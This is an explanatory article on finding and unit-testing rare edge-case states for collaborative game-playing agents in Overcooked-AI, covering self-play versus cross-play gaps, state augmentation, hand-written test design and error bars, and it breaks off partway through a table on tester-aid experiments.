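# Finding and testing edge-case states for collaborative agents in games

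## What is an edge-case state, and why do average scores miss it?

A collaborative agent is a program that plays a game on the same side as a person or another program. Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays a very large number of games and a training procedure shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned points. An edge-case state is a situation that rarely or never came up in training but could come up when people play with the agent. An agent with a high average score may break down in such a state, standing still or repeating one pointless action until time runs out. Test designers look for these states by thinking them up or running a search program, and then have to decide what a sensible agent would do in each one.

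In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) proposed testing collaborative agents the way programmers test software, one awkward situation at a time. They tried this in the cooking game Overcooked-AI.

### The game

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a small kitchen drawn on a grid. Some squares are floor, and the rest are counters, pots, a serving area, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. The chefs put three onions in a pot and leave them to cook for 20 timesteps. In each timestep, each chef takes one action. One of them then collects the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points and is the only way to score. Each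 chef has six possible actions: up, down, left, right, wait, and "interact", whose effect depends on the square the chef is facing. For example, a chef can interact with an onion dispenser to take an onion, or with an empty counter to put down an onion it is holding.

Minor rules produce many of the awkward states. Two chefs cannot stand on the same square, according to the player instructions on the HumanCompatibleAI site, so either one can block the other in a narrow passage. A chef carries one item at a time and a counter square holds one item (both rules are in the documentation for meltingpot-pz's *collaborative cooking*, a related game with tomatoes). A chef holding an onion when the kitchen needs a dish therefore has to get rid of the onion first, and a cluttered counter may have no room for it.

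The rules also vary between versions of the game. In the HumanCompatibleAI instructions, cooking begins once the third onion is in the pot. In *VS-Bench* (2025), a player has to start the pot manually. The soup then takes 5 timesteps to cook, compared with 30 in CoGrid, another reimplementation. A full pot that nobody has started can therefore occur in *VS-Bench* but not under the HumanCompatibleAI rules, so a test of that state makes sense only if the version is named.

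Failure is easy to see in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, where either chef can do every step alone. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played there with the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When the human player left dishes on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again, even though they could still do every step needed to make another soup.

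Overcooked has since become a standard test bed. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use it to study play with unfamiliar partners.

### States, policies and rollouts

Knott and colleagues describe the game as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of decisions that follow one another under some uncertainty, extended to several players. For two players it has these parts:

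- *S*, the set of states. One state records where both chefs stand and which way they face, what each one holds, what lies on every counter, and what is in each pot and how long it has cooked.
- *A*⁽¹⁾ and *A*⁽²⁾, the actions open to each player; here, the same six for both.
- *T*, the transition function, which takes a state and both players' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state.
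- *P*, the distribution from which the starting state comes.
- *R*, the reward, which both players share: 20 when somebody serves a soup and 0 otherwise.
- *γ*, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for a little less.

A policy, written *π*, is the rule by which a player picks actions. It gives a probability for each action in the present state, and it may also draw on the history of the game so far. The partner is whoever controls the other chef, and has a policy too. To produce a rollout, the computer draws a starting state from *P*, draws an action from each policy, applies *T* to get the next state, and carries on until time is up. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward of the pair:

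*J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) = E[ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ⁽¹⁾, *a*ₜ⁽²⁾) ]

where *s*ₜ is the state at timestep *t* and the two *a*ₜ are the players' actions. Nobody can compute this exactly in a game of any size, so researchers run a number of games and report the average points. Carroll and colleagues used 100 rollouts of 400 timesteps each.

The formula weights each state by how often these two policies reach it from a normal start, so a state they never reach counts for nothing, however badly the agent would act in it. The agent's own policy helps determine which states come up, so a practised agent can avoid most of the game. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide states into three groups. On-policy states are those an agent meets with more than negligible probability when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states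 are those it would meet only under some other policy. Unreachable states are valid descriptions of the game that no policy leads to from a normal start. The edge cases that matter for collaboration are mostly off-policy, or on-policy and very rare. Knott and colleagues suspect that training itself leaves these states unvisited, because once a policy finds a routine that earns points, nothing pushes it to explore the rest of the kitchen.

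### Edge cases in the state and edge cases in the partner

To the agent, the partner is a part of the environment whose workings are hidden. An agent may therefore fail because of an unusual kitchen arrangement or an unusual partner. Knott and colleagues separate the two by the pass condition, which is what the agent must do to pass the test. A test measures robustness to states if the pass condition would stay about the same with a different partner, and robustness to partners, which they call agent robustness, if it would change.

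Their example of a state test has a pot that needs an onion, a partner who already holds a dish, and an agent in the best position to fetch the onion. The agent should fetch it whatever the partner's habits are. The dish is part of the state because the partner is holding it at that moment. Knott and colleagues note that if the partner were empty-handed, fetching a dish and fetching an onion could both be right, depending on how the partner likes to play.

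In their example of a partner test, the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying a soup and insists on delivering it, so the agent should move aside. If the partner tended to step back and wait, the agent could continue its own errand with both players in the same positions. The pass condition therefore depends on how the partner tends to behave. Some partner tests also require the agent to remember earlier timesteps, because a partner who has left the keyboard looks the same in any single state as one who has paused for a moment.

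Zhang and colleagues describe a situation that looks like a state test but isn't one, because the reasonable action depends on the partner. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, their agent holds an onion and has two pots within reach. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearest pot, since the partner will probably bring another onion there. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to use the upper pot, where its onion completes a soup. A designer who required the nearest pot every time would penalize the agent for adapting to its partner.

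Knott and colleagues say that the criterion is approximate. A partner who stood in front of the serving area all game would stop any agent from scoring, so "a different partner" has to mean one who is at least trying to play. The two kinds of edge case are also connected in practice, because odd partners are one of the main causes of odd states.

### The arithmetic of rare states

Suppose a state arises in one game in 1,000, and the agent always fails in it. A researcher runs 100 test games. Each game misses the state with probability 0.999, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.90. Nine times out of ten, then, the evaluation contains no trace of the problem. If people go on to play a million games with the agent, the state will arise about 1,000 times. The same sum for other rates:

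| How often the state arises | Chance that 100 test games all miss it | Chance that 1,000 test games all miss it | Expected occurrences in a million games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 100 | 0.37 | under 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 1 game in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 |
| 1 game in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1 game in 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 10 |

The researcher would need about 3,000 games to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the one-in-1,000 state even once. That many games are easy to run with simulated partners, but not with people. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness with human players, and found that differences between the players obscured the signal unless the sample was huge.

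Even when a test game reaches an edge-case state, the average score may not reveal it. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play, where an agent practises only with itself, and these averaged 259 points in Cramped Room over 500 games, with a standard deviation of 1. A state that wiped out the whole score in one game in 1,000 would lower that average to about 258.7. If one such game turned up among the 500, it would lower the average by about half a point, well within the ordinary variation. A reader would need to see the scores game by game to have a chance of spotting the zero.

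These calculations make the generous assumption that games in use resemble the test games. People change how they play once they have an agent to play with, as Knott and colleagues point out, so the states change too. But the problem would exist even without this shift. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows why for chat systems, which are evaluated on hundreds or thousands of queries but receive billions a day in use. More queries bring out rarer failures, even when they all come from the same source.

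Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built the effect into a small navigation game in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. About 0.15 per cent of the game's layouts contain many traps, and the common layouts contain none. A test set of 96 layouts includes an average of 0.15 layouts with many traps, so it usually includes none, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts includes about three.

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from ordinary tests by scoring how close each test input comes to causing a failure, then extrapolating the trend in the ten highest scores to larger numbers of inputs. This often works well for language models, but it can badly underestimate the danger when the test set lacks a whole kind of input that turns up later. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can fix this if behaviour on the common inputs carries little information about behaviour on the rare ones. An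 agent's good games in a tidy kitchen may likewise reveal little about how it would cope with cluttered counters, so testers have to run it in a cluttered kitchen to find out.

### Unit tests, and where the analogy breaks

Programmers have long had a similar problem. A faulty program often gives the right answer on almost every input, so running it on typical inputs proves little. Programmers usually address this with unit tests, short pieces of code that run one part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with an answer written beforehand. They choose inputs that programs often get wrong, such as an empty list or a date on 29 February. Knott and colleagues apply this method to games. The chosen input becomes a starting state together with a partner, and the expected answer becomes a pass condition with a time limit. The designer places the agent in the state directly, so the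 test works however rarely that state arises in play.

As in ordinary software, passing every test does not prove that an agent is sound, because nobody can list every edge case. Learned agents also usually need more tests per situation than ordinary programs. A program that correctly handles a shopping basket of three items will probably handle four, because the same lines of code run in both cases, so one or two tests per situation are usually enough. A learned policy has no line of code for "there is a dish on the counter". Its behaviour comes from a neural network whose weights were all adjusted together during training, and moving the dish one square may change what the agent does. Knott and colleagues therefore write several variants of each situation, slightly shifting the objects, the agent and the partner.

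Witty and colleagues tested an agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along each segment of a grid for the first time. They started the agent in its usual position but with one segment already filled in, which if anything put it closer to finishing the level. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Players would not have encountered this failure, because no normal game starts with a filled segment, but it shows that a small, irrelevant change can disrupt a learned policy.

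More recent agents have the same weakness. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways that should make them no harder, such as changing colours, moving the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, or freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong while the ball was coming towards the agent. Freezing the paddle matters because it normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to judge the ball's height from it. Across 15 games with one alteration each, people's scores went up in 13. IMPALA, the most resilient of the standard deep-learning agents tested, lost more than half its performance in 10. These agents had trained on one fixed version of each game and played alone, so the figures do not carry over to Overcooked, but the reason for testing variants still applies there.

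Two agents trained by the same procedure can also behave differently. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents with the same method but different random seeds, then compared what they did in one state of the Counter Circuit kitchen, where the agent is just below a pot and holding an onion. Some preferred to walk left, others to move up to the pot or use it. A test result therefore applies only to the agent that was tested. Editing a program usually leaves most of its code unchanged, but retraining an agent can change its behaviour in any state, including those where it used to pass.

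## Why do partners lead agents into unfamiliar states?

Early in self-play, the two chefs wander and collide, and reach many different states. Once they find a routine that delivers soups, each chef practises only with a partner who follows it, and they rarely visit states outside it. Neither chef gains by leaving a routine that works. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with competitive games, where an opponent earns points by exploiting the other player's weaknesses and so keeps creating new situations.

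A new partner unintentionally takes the game out of this band. They might reach the pot three timesteps later than the agent's training partner would have, walk around the counter the other way, or put a dish on a counter that was empty in every game the agent learned from. These differences don't necessarily make the task harder. But training never shaped the agent's choices in the resulting state, and a poor choice there may lead to an even less familiar state.

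Agents broke down when Gessler and colleagues left dishes on the counters of Cramped Room. Some of these agents had trained with a population of partners or with a model of human play, so the weakness isn't limited to self-play. If an agent has no memory, it keeps picking up and putting down the same onion because doing so returns the kitchen to its state two timesteps earlier, where the agent makes the same choice again. The loop ends when the partner changes something or the agent happens to sample an unlikely action.

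### Unfamiliar states and clashing conventions

Researchers usually measure this weakness by training several agents separately and then pairing them up. If *J*(*π*_A, *π*_B) is the average score when the agent from training run A controls the first chef and the agent from run B controls the second, then:

self-play score of A = *J*(*π*_A, *π*_A)

cross-play score of A and B = ½ [*J*(*π*_A, *π*_B) + *J*(*π*_B, *π*_A)]

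The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A large gap shows that the agents depend on familiar partners, but not why. Leaving aside agents that trained badly, Gessler and colleagues consider two explanations. The new partner may lead the agent into unfamiliar states, or the two agents may have learned different conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work only when both players share them.

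*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which agents fail together only because their conventions differ. Two players each choose one of three actions, once and at the same time. They earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, they earn 1. Self-play can settle on the first action in one run and on the second in another. Two agents from runs that settled differently lose 2 together, and the average over many pairings is 0. The game has only one state, which every agent has seen many times, so training on more states could not help.

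Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game to show the opposite case. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of *N* buttons, and one of 2*N* light bulbs comes on in front of Bob. If she presses button *a*, bulb 2*a* lights up for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Even bulbs always mean a cat and odd bulbs a dog, so Alice and Bob don't need to agree on anything beforehand.

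Suppose Bob trains with an Alice who always presses button 3. He learns that bulb 6 means a cat and bulb 7 means a dog, and learns nothing about the other bulbs. When a new Alice presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up and Bob's guess is arbitrary. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of players separately. Each pair succeeded together, but the players failed when they swapped partners. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw all the bulbs during training and then guessed correctly with every Alice. The first ten pairs failed after swapping because each Bob had seen too few bulbs, although the scores alone suggest that the pairs had developed incompatible codes.

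### Training from the states that other agents produce

To find out which explanation fits Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play. They then trained ten more with a procedure they call state augmentation, which works as follows:

1. The agents play several games in every pairing, without learning from them.
2. The program stores every tenth state of these games in a pool. A game of 400 timesteps would supply 40 states.
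3. Each agent trains in self-play, but each game starts from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. The program empties the pool and repeats the process with the improved agents, for ten rounds in all.

Both groups trained for the same total number of timesteps. Knott and colleagues had earlier taken starting states from human games for a similar purpose.

In this procedure an agent meets the states that other agents produce, but it never trains with those agents. Whatever it does from a stored state, it does with a copy of itself. Two different agents therefore have no chance to develop a shared convention by practising together, and Gessler and colleagues credit any rise in cross-play scores to the wider range of states. These are their average scores over 500 games:

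| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 | – |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 | 60% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 | 13% |
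| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 | 42% |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with, probably because few strategies score well in them. In Counter Circuit, the ordinary cross-play average was 59, but some pairings scored as well as in self-play while others failed entirely. After state augmentation, no pairing failed entirely in any kitchen.

The procedure nearly closes the gap in Forced Coordination, but 60 per cent of the gap remains in Coordination Ring and 42 per cent in Counter Circuit, although Gessler and colleagues say that it nearly closes in all the kitchens. One reason is that self-play scores also rose. In Coordination Ring, some of the augmented agents found a faster routine worth about 300 points. The augmented agents' cross-play scores are only 16 points below ordinary agents' self-play scores in Coordination Ring and 23 points below in Counter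 Circuit. Unfamiliar states therefore seem to cause most of the complete breakdowns, but the experiment does not show what causes the remaining gap.

The result has two further limits. The agents that filled the pool were also the test partners, so each agent had practised from the kinds of state its test partners tend to produce, whereas a person would produce others. The shared pool may also pass habits from one agent to another. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies. Suppose these are circling the kitchen clockwise and circling it anticlockwise. An anticlockwise agent that starts from a stored state in which both chefs are halfway through a clockwise lap may learn to finish the lap, and so pick up part of the other convention without training with an agent that follows it.

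The two explanations are hard to separate completely when both players can see the whole kitchen. As Gessler and colleagues point out, an agent that sees the full state can work out every good joint plan, and will fail only if its partner picks one that immediately clashes. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) supports their view that the original kitchens pose few problems of this kind. All five have only onions and a single recipe, so the only thing an agent is unsure of about its partner is where it will go.

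### Rival explanations for the original kitchens

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found much larger gaps after ordinary self-play: 246 points in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination, 126 in Counter Circuit and 66 in Cramped Room. Gessler and colleagues had found a gap of only 2 in Cramped Room, so the gap evidently depends on how the agents trained as well as on the kitchen.

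Kang and colleagues blame conventions and propose training with more varied partners. They penalize some partners for coming near certain states, so those partners learn detours. The main agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself. It scored 316 in cross-play on Coordination Ring and 168 on Counter Circuit, compared with 41 and 32 for ordinary self-play. Without the detouring partners in training, the Counter Circuit score fell to 38. This shows that the partners matter, but they also lead the agent into new states, so exposure to either new conventions or new states could explain the improvement.

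Their results also show that a small gap doesn't mean agents cooperate well. One method they compared, which trains an agent with a deliberately varied population, scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play in Forced Coordination. The gap was just 5 points, but its agents did badly with everyone.

Forkel and colleagues reduced the gap by increasing one setting of ordinary self-play, the entropy bonus. This bonus rewards randomness, and training procedures often include a small one to stop an agent from committing to one action too early. They proved that a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, which treats symmetrical options alike. The proof assumes an idealized form of training in which the policy is a table with separate entries for every possible history. In their three-action game, agents trained with a large bonus all choose the third action, because a partner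 who might choose either of the first two makes both risky.

For Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues raised the bonus weight as high as 0.5, while the earlier work that they knew of had used at most 0.1. After training, they made each agent always take its most probable action. As the bonus grew, cross-play scores approached self-play scores, and in some kitchens both kept improving up to the highest setting. The researchers attribute this to the agents losing arbitrary conventions. However, chefs who often act at random also visit much more of the kitchen during training, so the agents may have improved because they had seen more states.

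Jha and colleagues improved play with new partners by running self-play across many generated kitchens, which fits the view that agents need wider experience of states. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) puts more weight on conventions, because many different joint plans in Overcooked earn similar scores. In its version of the game, players choose whole tasks, such as chopping or delivering, instead of single steps. Small differences in route and timing therefore probably matter less, and the choice of plan is probably the main source of trouble.

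### Kitchens with hidden information

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to pose problems that agents would not solve by experiencing more states. In their experiments, each chef starts in a random position and can see only up to two squares away. The game picks one of two recipes at random, and only a chef close enough to an indicator can see which one. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a chef who cannot see the indicator gains nothing on average by alternating between the recipes. Without this randomness, two agents could memorize a single sequence of moves and ignore everything they saw.

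The new kitchens come in three types, each with a simpler and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the chef who can see the recipe can press a button that reveals it to the other chef, at a cost in points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but the game signals when a delivery is correct. The chefs have to use this feedback to work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, one chef has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other brings to the pot.

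State augmentation helped much less here than in the original game:

| Kitchen | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Augmented cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 210 | −17 | 176 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 175 | −16 | 183 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 220 | −55 | 230 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 220 | −12 | 142 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 138 | 112 | 54 |
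| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 140 | 60 | 138 |

Cross-play improved greatly only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. In the wide Test-Time Protocol kitchen, the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank mostly because self-play scores fell from 194 to 137. In recordings of the games, agents used private signals, such as an ingredient on the middle counter. A partner who had learned a different code would stall or keep delivering the wrong soup. The earlier agents stalled in a similar way among scattered dishes, but for a different reason.

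Gessler and colleagues conclude that even exhaustive state coverage is not enough in these kitchens, but their experiment did not test this, because the pool held only a sample of states from ten agents' games. Agents in OvercookedV2 also have a memory that is blank at the start of every rollout, so an agent that starts from a stored state practises without the earlier observations from which it might have learned the recipe. The conclusion still holds for arbitrary signals, because seeing an onion on the middle counter in any number of kitchens cannot teach an agent what an unfamiliar partner means by putting one there.

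Part of the gap in OvercookedV2 comes from how the program presents the kitchen to the agent. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) retested the simple Demo Cook kitchen and found a gap of about 63 points for ordinary self-play, less than half the original 138. The paper also retested Other-Play, which randomly swaps the ingredient labels for each chef during training so that the pair cannot rely on a code such as "an onion on the counter means recipe one". Other-Play scored 117 in cross-play, compared with 47 in the original experiment.

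Benintendi and colleagues attribute the higher Other-Play score to centring the agent's view on the chef. Gessler and colleagues had placed each chef's limited view on a map of the whole kitchen, with zeros for everything out of sight. With the map, agents developed extra habits tied to particular squares. The two set-ups differ enough that Benintendi and colleagues treat the older score only as a reference. In a centred view, a pot two squares to the chef's left looks much the same anywhere in the kitchen, but on the map it looks different at each position. The same state can therefore be familiar to one agent and out of distribution for another that has played the same games.

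To begin separating the possible causes of a single failure, a tester can have two copies of the agent play from the troublesome state. The copies share the same conventions, so if they also get stuck, clashing conventions can't be the reason. If they don't get stuck, the original partner may have followed a different convention, or may have led the agent into another unfamiliar state a few timesteps later. To tell which, the tester has to go through the original game step by step. In kitchens with hidden information, the copies also need the observations from before that state, or they may fail only because they don't know the recipe.

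## How do designers find edge-case states and write tests for them by hand?

Knott and colleagues listed situations that an agent might handle badly, then turned each one into a test with exact starting states, a pass condition and a time limit. Finally, they watched trained agents and played with them to find situations they had missed.

### From a situation to a test

Knott and colleagues drew up the list by brainstorming. For states, they thought of cooked but undelivered soups, cluttered counters, and an agent holding something useless. Each entry describes a type of problem, so the same clutter elsewhere in the kitchen doesn't count as a new entry.

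They developed the method in the kitchens that Carroll and colleagues had built. Since it might have come to suit only those, they designed four new kitchens and wrote a fresh set of tests for them. One of the new kitchens has a corridor too narrow for two chefs to pass, and another is a large open room. The set contains ten kinds of test, five about the partner and these five about the state:

| Starting situation | What the agent must do |
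|---|---|
| A soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| The agent is holding the wrong object for the circumstances | Put it down on a counter |
| The agent is in a place where it would be unlikely to be | Adapt and carry on playing |
| There is an unlikely number of objects on the counters | Carry on playing |

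A program can check the first three responses directly. "Carry on playing" is too vague to check until the designer sets up a kitchen that needs one particular thing next. Knott and colleagues do this in their onion test, where a pot needs an onion and the partner already holds a dish, so playing as normal means fetching an onion and putting it in the pot. They use this test as an example of both the second situation and the fifth.

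The second response also depends on where things are. The dispensers never run out, so an agent could reasonably ignore a dish on a counter unless the dish is clearly closer than the dispenser.

### The right response must be obvious

Knott and colleagues kept a starting state only if a person, "given enough time to plan", would find it obvious what the agent should do. Because the person may stop the game and count squares while the agent has to act at every timestep, a state can be hard for the agent and still be a fair test.

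With this rule, the designer doesn't have to calculate the best possible play, which would take a lot of work and depend on what the partner did next. The rule also makes failures easier to interpret, because an agent could otherwise fail for choosing one sensible response when the designer required another.

Designers can sometimes remove an ambiguity by adding a detail to the state, such as the partner's dish in the onion test. Knott and colleagues dropped situations for which they could not find a clear version.

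Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, applied the idea of unit tests to agents built on language models, following the same rule. They picked 66 edge cases by hand: 25 from Overcooked, 28 from the card game Hanabi and 13 from two maze-chase games. In one Overcooked case, a chef is about to put the third onion in the pot and the other chef must decide what to do next. They wrote three multiple-choice questions about each state, one of which asks for the best next action, instead of running the game from it. They threw out every question or scenario that seemed at all ambiguous.

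### Several starts for each situation

Knott and colleagues slightly varied the starting positions of the objects and chefs, since small differences can change what a learned policy does. An agent might pass from one arrangement by luck and fail from another, so a score based on a single arrangement would be a poor measure of how it handles the situation in general.

The correct response must be the same in every variant. If the designer moves the partner next to the onion dispenser and takes away its dish, fetching the onion may become the partner's job, and the pass condition would no longer be valid. The designer therefore has to check that the correct response is still obvious in each variant.

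### Finding more situations by playing

Brainstorming alone misses some edge cases, so Knott and colleagues trained a number of agents by different methods and watched them play together. The researchers then played several games with the agents, behaving in ways uncommon for people and steering towards states the agents were unlikely to have met. In a shorter version of the paper, Knott and colleagues describe this as comparing what training covered with what the game allows.

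Such play can reveal failures like the breakdowns among stray dishes in Cramped Room. To turn a failure into a test, a designer has to work out which part of the state caused it, describe the situation in general terms, and write several clean starting states with an obvious right answer.

The designer finds these situations by watching particular agents fail, so the tests tend to be hard for agents of the same type. An agent trained in another way might pass them and fail in situations nobody tested. Because the tests are chosen this way, a score of 60 per cent doesn't imply that the agent would mishandle 40 per cent of the unusual states it met in use.

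Knott and colleagues then checked that a sensible player could pass the tests by running them on a hand-written planning program, which lists the jobs to be done in the kitchen, chooses one and works out a route. At its most capable settings, the planner passed 86 per cent of the state tests, while no trained agent scored above 65 per cent on the suite. Most of the tests can therefore be passed, so faulty pass conditions can't be the main reason for low scores. The check is weaker evidence that the required responses are the right ones, because the same team designed the planner and the tests and could have built the same assumptions into each.

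### A worked example: dishes on the counters

The following test of cluttered counters is an invented example, including its starting states, time limit and results.

The kitchen is modelled on Cramped Room. Its floor is three squares wide and two deep. The pot is in the middle of the back wall, with a counter on each side. There is an onion dispenser at each end of the back row of the floor and a counter at each end of the front row. The front wall has the dish dispenser, a counter and the serving area, from left to right. Five counters are within reach in total.

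In the starting state, the pot holds two onions and there are dishes on four of the five counters. The agent is empty-handed, and the partner is holding a dish.

The agent passes the test if it puts an onion in the pot, by any route and from any dispenser. The soup needs one more onion and the partner already has a dish for it, so a person would see at once what was missing.

The partner is a simple program that holds on to its dish and waits for the soup. If it put the dish down and fetched the onion first, the agent could not meet the pass condition. The designer can repeat the test with a partner that walks about while holding the dish. If the agent should still fetch the onion, this is a state test.

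From the front right square, the agent needs six actions: step to the back row, turn to the dispenser, take an onion, step in front of the pot, turn to it and put the onion in. The time limit is 20 timesteps rather than six so that an agent can pause and still pass. A limit of 400 would be too long, because an agent could juggle dishes for most of the game, escape by a lucky random action and still pass.

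The designer runs ten rollouts from each of the five starting states, for a total of 50. Knott and colleagues used the same number in their evaluation.

| Start | Agent begins | Partner begins | Counter left empty | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | front right | front left | front | 10 |
| B | front right | front left | back left | 9 |
| C | front middle | front left | front | 8 |
| D | front left | front right | front | 2 |
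| E | back middle | front left | back left | 1 |

The score is the proportion of rollouts that the agent passes, here 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. The separate rows are more useful for fixing the agent, because they show that it does well when it starts at the front right and badly when it starts at the front left or directly in front of the pot.

The designer should also run the same five starts with the counters cleared. If the agent still fails from D and E, the cause is an unlikely position that the agent can't handle, not the dishes.

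### How much a score of 60 per cent tells

Rollouts vary because the agent's policy, and often the partner's, picks actions partly at random. Another 50 rollouts would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures roughly how far such a score typically falls from the true pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tests of language models, and the same arithmetic applies to games. If *p* is the proportion passed and *n* is the number of independent rollouts:

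standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 ) ≈ 0.07

The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 46 to 74 per cent.

That calculation treats the 50 rollouts as independent samples of the situation "there are many dishes on the counters". They would be independent if each one began from a different, randomly chosen arrangement, but the worked example has only five arrangements, and ten rollouts from start A mostly repeat the same information. In the extreme case, an agent always passes from three of the starts and always fails from the other two. The designer then has five observations, however many rollouts they run, and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), about 22 percentage points.

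Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping. The uncertainty has two parts. Suppose there are *m* starting states and *K* rollouts from each. Let *V* be the variance of the true pass rate from one start to another, and *W* the average variance of repeated rollouts from the same start. Then:

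variance of the score = ( *V* + *W*/*K* ) / *m*

Running more rollouts from each start reduces *W*/*K* but not *V*. Only adding more starts reduces *V*'s contribution to the standard error. In one of Miller's examples, the true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Fifty starts with one rollout each then give a standard error of 7 percentage points, while five starts with ten rollouts each give 14.

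The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the table's average pass rate is to treat each start's pass rate as one observation. The five rates are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the standard error of their average is about 19 percentage points. This figure is rough because there are only five observations and a designer chooses the arrangements by hand, not at random. If the designer cared only about these five starts, the standard error would be between 4 and 5 points. But players will leave the dishes in other arrangements, so the larger figure is usually the relevant one.

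The same reasoning affects how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among starts. Running 50 starts once each gives the most precise score for the situation as a whole. Running five starts ten times each shows which of those arrangements cause trouble, but makes the overall score less precise. If the agent always takes its most probable action and nothing else in the test is random, every repeat is identical, so one rollout per start is enough.

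A designer comparing two agents should run both from the same starting states. If one agent scored 60 per cent and the other 70 on independent samples of 50 rollouts each, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of more than 9 points. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, here each starting state, and averaging those differences. If both agents tend to score lower from the same starts, much of the variation cancels out. His formula gives half the variance for the comparison if the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

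### The limits of one person's imagination

More rollouts won't test a situation that designers left off the list. There is some evidence about how people write such lists, but it comes from tests of language models.

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 20 graduate students looked for faults in ChatGPT's judgement of whether a text was for or against something, such as feminism. Each student had half an hour for a task with a tool that suggested related topics generated by a language model, and half an hour for another task without it. They listed 57.6 per cent more topics with the tool, and these fell into 47.7 per cent more distinct groups. Without it, they increasingly returned to topics close to those they already had.

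The third step of Knott and colleagues' procedure could have the same weakness. A designer who discovers that stray dishes confuse an agent may try more dishes, then onions, then dishes in the corners, and never think of blocked corridors. However, the suggestions in the experiment had their own bias. Students who used them rarely explored some topics that others had thought of, such as science education. Students also found about 11 failures on average with or without the suggestions. Yang and colleagues expect the wider list to help in longer sessions, but they did not test this.

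A plain list of things to consider may help even without a program to generate it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment with 18 people who had experience with language software. They spent two hours testing a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six of them worked without help. Another six received short descriptions of abilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events. The last six also had templates for producing many variations of a sentence. The averages per person were:

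| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Abilities covered | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
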